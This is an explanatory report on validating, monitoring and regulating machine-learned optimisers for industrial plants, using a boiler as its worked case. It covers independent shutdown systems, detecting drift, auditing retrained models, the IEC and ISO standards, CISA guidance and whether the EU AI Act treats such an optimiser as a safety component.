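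In one application, operators of a distillation column that separates 1-butene received a dashboard based on the model in late 2024. Evonik's researchers reported in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026 that daily steam use then fell by an average of 6%, while the product stayed within specification. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison. The feedstock, production rate or weather may also have changed, and operators may have paid more attention to steam use simply because the dashboard displayed it.

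A stronger test would switch the recommendations on and off on randomly chosen days. If daily steam use varies by 5% for other reasons, 30 days with the recommendations and 30 without would measure the saving to within about 2.5 percentage points, provided the days are independent. In a press release about a separate trial in Singapore, Evonik and Imubit (2026) say they will establish performance baselines while operators receive only advice. They had no results when the trial began in April.

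In 2016 Google reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. By 2018 a later version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those with very uncertain predictions and chose from the rest. The local control system checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators, who could take back control at any time. Google put the average saving at about 30%. In later experiments at two commercial buildings, Google researchers reported savings of 9% and 13%. Engineers elsewhere probably shouldn't plan on 40%, although the lower figures don't show that the method became less effective, because the sites and baselines differ.

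*DeepThermal* was used at coal-fired plants, where its developers reported efficiency gains of at most 0.56%. The operators' review of the chosen settings was the main safeguard against errors in the learned simulator affecting the boiler. The developers had also included operating limits in the training problem.

In the 1990s, a group including the British generator PowerGen and the American utility Southern Company developed the Generic NOx Control Intelligent System (GNOCIS) to tune coal boilers. It fitted neural networks to a boiler's operating data and searched for settings that would reduce nitrogen oxides or improve efficiency. Plants could use it to advise operators or let it send set-points to the control system.

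Human review becomes less practical as decisions become more frequent. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, gave reinforcement learning control of a distillation column where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. An engineer could not examine each of the roughly 96 adjustments a day. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a manager at ENEOS explains that the company deliberately left conventional controllers in place where they already worked well. This limits what the new system controls, and if it fails, operators can go back to adjusting the two valves themselves.

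### Protection that does not use the surrogate

A plant needs protection that works even if the network, the optimiser and the operators' judgement are all wrong. The control system can reject any set-point outside fixed bounds and limit how fast a setting may change. A separate shutdown system can cut the fuel when the metal gets too hot. The next section covers the standards for such systems.

The shutdown system also needs its own sensors. If it shares a thermometer with the network and that thermometer reads 15 °C low, a shutdown set for 600 °C happens at 615 °C. The network's predictions would also be too low, because it learned from the same readings. A second thermometer on the same tube would reveal the fault. Engineers also have to prevent the optimiser's software from changing the shutdown value, because otherwise one error could disable both the optimiser and the shutdown system.

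The normal search for settings should not rely on triggering the protection systems. Kirschner and colleagues note that restarting the accelerator takes time and that operators often treat the interlock level as off limits, even though the interlocks exist to prevent damage. A boiler that shuts down suddenly also cools and reheats rapidly, which strains its metal, so a search that finds the plant's limits by causing shutdowns can wear out the plant.

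Shutdowns also leave gaps in the data. On the accelerator, the beam stopped before the computer recorded the reading that had exceeded its limit. Software that deletes incomplete records would remove every serious failure from the training data. The 2026 review describes methods that avoid this by recording each attempt as a success or a failure and fitting a model to those outcomes, even when the measurement is missing.

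#### Slow damage and missing sensors

A shutdown system reacts when a measured value crosses a threshold, so it does not prevent damage that builds up below the threshold. Stray electrons gradually demagnetise the permanent magnets in the Paul Scherrer Institute's X-ray laser. Each small loss of electrons may be harmless, but a search that accepts slightly higher losses for months could weaken the magnets.

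Boiler tubes have a similar problem called creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under pressure. Engineers often estimate it with the Larson–Miller formula, which treats

T·(20 + log₁₀ t)

as constant for a given steel and stress, where T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time to failure in hours. By this formula, a tube that would last 100,000 hours at 580 °C would last about 51,000 hours at 590 °C. If the shutdown temperature is 600 °C, the boiler could run at 590 °C for years without a shutdown and lose half the life of its tubes. Engineers can catch this by adding up the estimated damage from the recorded temperatures and inspecting the tubes earlier if it grows too fast. They can also give the optimiser a limit on average temperature as well as on the peak.

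Safe limits are harder to enforce on quantities that have no sensors. Suppose the boiler has thermometers on the ten tubes that ran hottest under the old settings. A new burner tilt moves the hot gas, and an eleventh tube becomes the hottest. All ten readings fall, so the new setting looks safer, but the shutdown system would not respond if the eleventh tube overheated. Before a trial that changes the pattern of heating, engineers should check whether the existing sensors would still be in the right places, and fit temporary ones if not.

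### Detecting drift

After a successful trial, engineers have to keep comparing the model's predictions with the plant's behavior. According to Chen and colleagues, a twin needs continual validation, drift detection and adaptation throughout its working life.

Each day, the engineers can record the measured metal temperature minus the predicted one. If this gap normally has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the days are independent, the weekly average has a standard deviation of about 1.1 °C. An alarm set at a weekly average of +3 °C would then go off by mistake about once in five years. If fouling warms the tubes by 0.5 °C a week, the true gap reaches 3 °C after six weeks, so the margin has to cover at least that much undetected drift. In practice, one day's gap resembles the next, which makes false alarms more frequent, so engineers should set the threshold from past records.

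A growing gap has several possible causes, and retraining isn't the right response to all of them. The plant may have changed, the search may have moved to a region where the network was always wrong, or a sensor may have failed. Running the plant at fixed reference settings once a month, with the same load and coal, helps distinguish these causes. If the temperature measured at the reference settings has risen from 566 to 570 °C since the previous check, either the plant or the thermometer has changed, and a second thermometer can show which. If that temperature is the same but the gap at the new settings is large, the network is probably wrong at the new settings.

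Retraining on data from a faulty sensor makes the problem worse. If the thermometer begins to read 3 °C low, the gap moves to −3 °C. If the program retrains automatically, the model would learn the lower readings, and the next search would run the metal 3 °C hotter than before. Alarms should therefore respond to both positive and negative gaps, even though only a positive gap looks dangerous.

Engineers can agree on other triggers in advance:

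- The current load, weather or fuel lies outside the validity domain.
- Operators have started refusing many more recommendations than they used to.
- Someone has cleaned the furnace, replaced a burner or recalibrated a sensor.
- The corrections from modifier adaptation have grown beyond a set size, such as 5 °C.
- The shutdown system has acted, or a reading has crossed a warning level.

### Retraining and checking again

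The records from a plant under optimisation are often poor training data. A good optimiser keeps the boiler in a narrow range of settings and adjusts the air supply by its own rule. A network trained only on those records can get the effect of air wrong, as the earlier network did when it learned from the operators' habits. Engineers can keep older data that still apply and add small planned changes in settings that don't follow the optimiser's rule. Mendez and colleagues reserve some runs of their system for actions that help estimate the twin's parameters rather than improve performance. They fixed the timing of these runs in their tests, but suggest triggering them when prediction errors grow or performance stops improving.

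The old audit and proofs do not cover a retrained network. Engineers can first run the new network alongside the old one for a few weeks, without letting it change any settings. This tests the new network's predictions at the settings the old network chose, but not at those it would choose itself. To test its predictions there, they need a new audit and another trial in small steps, and they should keep the old network ready in case the trial fails.

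If a network updates itself continuously, engineers have no time to run these checks on each version, so it is more practical to update it in batches and check each version before it controls anything. Between batches, engineers can let a simple correction follow slow changes such as fouling, as long as they cap it. For example, if the correction can lower the boiler's predicted temperature by at most 2 °C, a faulty thermometer cannot lead the search to choose settings that run the metal more than 2 °C hotter before someone investigates.

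## Standards, law and the case for accepting the system

The person who approves an optimiser for a boiler is usually not the person who built it, and may be the plant's safety manager, an insurer or a public official. The standards and guidance available to these reviewers mostly deal with learned optimisers in general terms, and much of the guidance is voluntary.

### Continuing checks

The National Academies want verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (estimating how wrong the predictions could be and why) to be part of a twin's design, creation and deployment. A validation report written on the day of installation is therefore not enough. But the Academies also say that continual validation, and all three checks under extrapolation, need more research. A reviewer can therefore ask engineers how they handle extrapolation but can't hold them to an agreed method.

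The National Academies published their report in December 2023 as advice on research, so nobody has to comply with it. In briefing slides, they add that there is currently more publicity about digital twins than evidence that they succeed.

### Control and protection in the process-safety standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards relevant to a boiler are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies it to the process industries. IEC 61511-1 sets requirements so that a plant can rely on its safety instrumented system to reach or keep a safe state (IEC, 2017). On the boiler, the safety instrumented system is the separate shutdown system that cuts the fuel.

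A plant's ordinary control system doesn't have to meet these requirements if it is separate enough that its faults cannot weaken the safety system. The optimiser belongs on the control side, so its builders don't have to certify the network as a safety device. But engineers shouldn't count the temperature limit in the search as a layer of protection, because an error that makes the network predict too low a temperature for a hot setting would also defeat the limit.

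The optimiser's failure rate still matters when the shutdown system is separate. The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. At SIL 2, a function that is rarely needed may fail on up to one demand in 100. Suppose the boiler's shutdown function fails that often, and that overheating tubes used to require it once in ten years. The shutdown system would then fail to stop an overheating about once in 1,000 years.

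The optimiser in the earlier case makes hourly choices with a 1% failure rate, which gives about 88 violations a year. If one in ten of these reaches the shutdown temperature, the shutdown system faces about nine demands a year and fails on one about every 11 years. The standards also assess a safety function differently when it faces more than one demand a year. The optimiser could therefore invalidate the boiler's safety study without any change to the shutdown system.

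Reviewers should check which editions a supplier means. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the first part of the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A catalogue entry lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on that part. The new edition will have more detailed requirements on staff competence and the independence of safety assessors. The main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017. The pack that IEC (2026) sells as "IEC 61511:2026" contains the same texts, so it is not a new edition.

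### Functional safety and AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function
- ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

The boiler is an example of the second use, but small decisions could add the others. If one of its hottest tubes had no thermometer and an engineer fed the network's predicted temperature to the shutdown system, the network would become part of a safety function. If engineers used the network to choose the temperature that triggers a shutdown, they would be relying on it to help design a safety function.

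TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to the testing company Nemko. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on the draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a reviewer can use TR 5469 to structure questions but cannot ask for a certificate of compliance with TS 22440.

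### Guidance from cyber-security agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with eight partner agencies on 3 December 2025. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. For the boiler, the most useful recommendations are:

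- Test the system away from the plant first, then on realistic equipment that is not in production.
- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Set thresholds at which the plant goes back to control without AI.
- Log the AI system's inputs and outputs, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.
- Send data out of the control network to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to that network.

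The last recommendation suits an optimiser that only advises. An optimiser that changes settings itself needs a path back into the control system, so the reviewer should ask who else could use that path and which commands the control system accepts through it.

CISA and its partners advise on where to test but not on which configurations to test, so a reviewer has to request a selection-aware audit separately. They also recommend continuously refining models with new data, but on the boiler, engineers should do this in batches and audit each new network.

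The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They also advise owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before adding AI.

### Whether the optimiser is a safety component in EU law

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Under Annex III, a system can be high-risk if it is used as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of electricity and heating. If the invented boiler belongs to a power station, whether its optimiser is high-risk depends on what "safety component" means. A boiler that only makes steam for its owner's factory would probably fall outside this category.

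The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified the term in July 2026. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, user assistance or automation. But Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

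#### The case against

Under the amended rules, the provider determines the intended purpose of the boiler's optimiser, and it sells the optimiser to save fuel. The search includes a temperature limit only because saving fuel could otherwise overheat the tubes. If the provider advertised the optimiser as a way to prevent tube failures, it would weaken the argument that its intended purpose is to save fuel.

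The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* also support exclusion. A system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand is out of scope because other systems handle the core safety functions. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is out of scope because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

#### The case for

A bad recommendation could cause a steam tube to burst and injure someone nearby, so Article 6(1b) would apply even though the optimiser's purpose is to save fuel. A system that only gives advice may still count as high-risk. The European Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdown, but excludes a similar detector whose findings a human operator checks.

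The traffic examples are closer to the difference between advising and controlling. A system that adjusts traffic lights is in scope, but one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not.

#### The more likely answer

Whether a boiler optimiser is a safety component depends largely on whether "would endanger" assumes that the plant's other protections work. If it does, a bad recommendation usually just wastes fuel or causes a shutdown. If it doesn't, almost any boiler optimiser is a safety component, and the exclusion for performance optimisation would have little effect for such equipment. The first reading is more plausible and fits the Commission's examples better.

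An optimiser that only advises operators, on a boiler with an independent shutdown system, is therefore probably not a safety component. The case for counting it as one is stronger if it changes settings itself, and strongest if nothing else would prevent an injury. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, similarly describes the infrastructure category as narrow, with several conditions, all of which a system must meet.

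None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them in May 2026, before the new paragraphs became law.

#### Which date applies

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, which include the power station's optimiser if it is a safety component. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The later date would apply to the optimiser if a manufacturer supplied it as a safety component of the boiler itself and the boiler required third-party assessment under one of those laws, such as the one on pressure equipment.

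For a privately run plant, a system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining counts as such a change. Allowing an advisory optimiser to change settings itself would be harder to treat as a minor change.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status because they pose no significant risk of harm. A provider claiming this exemption must document its assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and the authorities can ask to see it. A reviewer should ask for a written classification even if the provider believes the optimiser is not a safety component.

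### A safety argument for the boiler

A safety argument consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the gap the evidence leaves. The overall claim for the invented boiler could be that the tubes rarely exceed 580 °C when operators follow the recommendations, and that the shutdown system acts before a hotter tube becomes dangerous. Five smaller claims support it. The evidence in the table is also invented.

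| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the operating range | Records at loads from 70% to 100% with both usual coals, plus step tests of each setting | No data for a third coal |
| The search is restricted | The software rejects settings outside the convex hull of the data or with a predicted temperature above 574 °C | The network can be wrong inside the hull |
| Engineers measured the error at selected settings | 299 searches on a simulator without a failure, and 19 on the boiler, where the network underestimated the temperature by at most 5 °C | The simulator leaves out some effects, and 19 trials can miss rare conditions |
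| The protection system is independent | Separate thermometers and logic, a tested fuel cut-off, and no access for the optimiser | Slow damage below 600 °C, and tubes without thermometers |
| Engineers monitor the model | A daily comparison with measurements, and an alarm at a weekly average error of 3 °C | Drift below 3 °C triggers no alarm |

The reviewer has to read the rows together. An error of 5 °C fits within the 6 °C margin, but another 3 °C of undetected drift would bring the total to 8 °C, and a tube with a predicted temperature of 574 °C could then reach 582 °C. Lowering the highest permitted prediction to 572 °C would cover both the error and the drift, but the engineers would then have to repeat the measurements.

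If the engineers have no measurements at the settings the search picked and offer only the held-out error, with its standard deviation of 3 °C, they cannot support the third claim, which is about those settings. They also don't know how often the 6 °C margin would fail there.

The claims about the search's restrictions and the independent protection can still hold, because their evidence doesn't depend on held-out error. The overall claim fails, though, because there is no evidence that overheating is rare. The shutdown system might have to act nine times a year, as in the earlier calculation, or almost never.

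Held-out error can't establish the first claim either, because it would not reveal whether the model had learned the wrong sign for an effect from the operators' habits. The step tests are the evidence that it did not.

### Questions for the reviewer

If an answer is unsatisfactory, the reviewer can still let the project continue, with the network running but no one acting on its recommendations, while the engineers collect the missing evidence. If the evidence supports advisory use only, the reviewer should state that limit in the approval, so that a later switch to automatic control requires a new review.

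| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| How large is the error at settings the search picked? | The engineers have only held-out error, or they audited an earlier version of the network |
| How do you know what each setting does on its own? | All the data come from normal operation, and nobody has tested the effects |
| What keeps the search near the data? | Only the lowest and highest recorded value of each setting |
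| What does the proof cover, if there is one? | The network alone, with no supported bound on its error on the boiler |
| What happens if operators apply the worst setting the software can recommend? | Nobody has worked it out, or the answer relies on the network's own prediction |
| What does the shutdown system share with the optimiser? | A sensor or software whose failure could disable both, or nobody knows |
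| How often will the shutdown system have to act? | Nobody has updated the safety study since adding the optimiser |
| Could a new setting make a tube without a thermometer the hottest? | Yes, or nobody has checked |
| How much drift can occur before an alarm, and does the margin cover it? | There is no alarm threshold, or the margin is too small |
| How do operators go back to ordinary control? | They have no written procedure, or they have never practised it |
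| What happens after retraining? | The new network starts choosing settings before anyone has audited it |
| For a plant in the EU, is the optimiser a safety component? | Nobody has written down a classification and the reasons for it |
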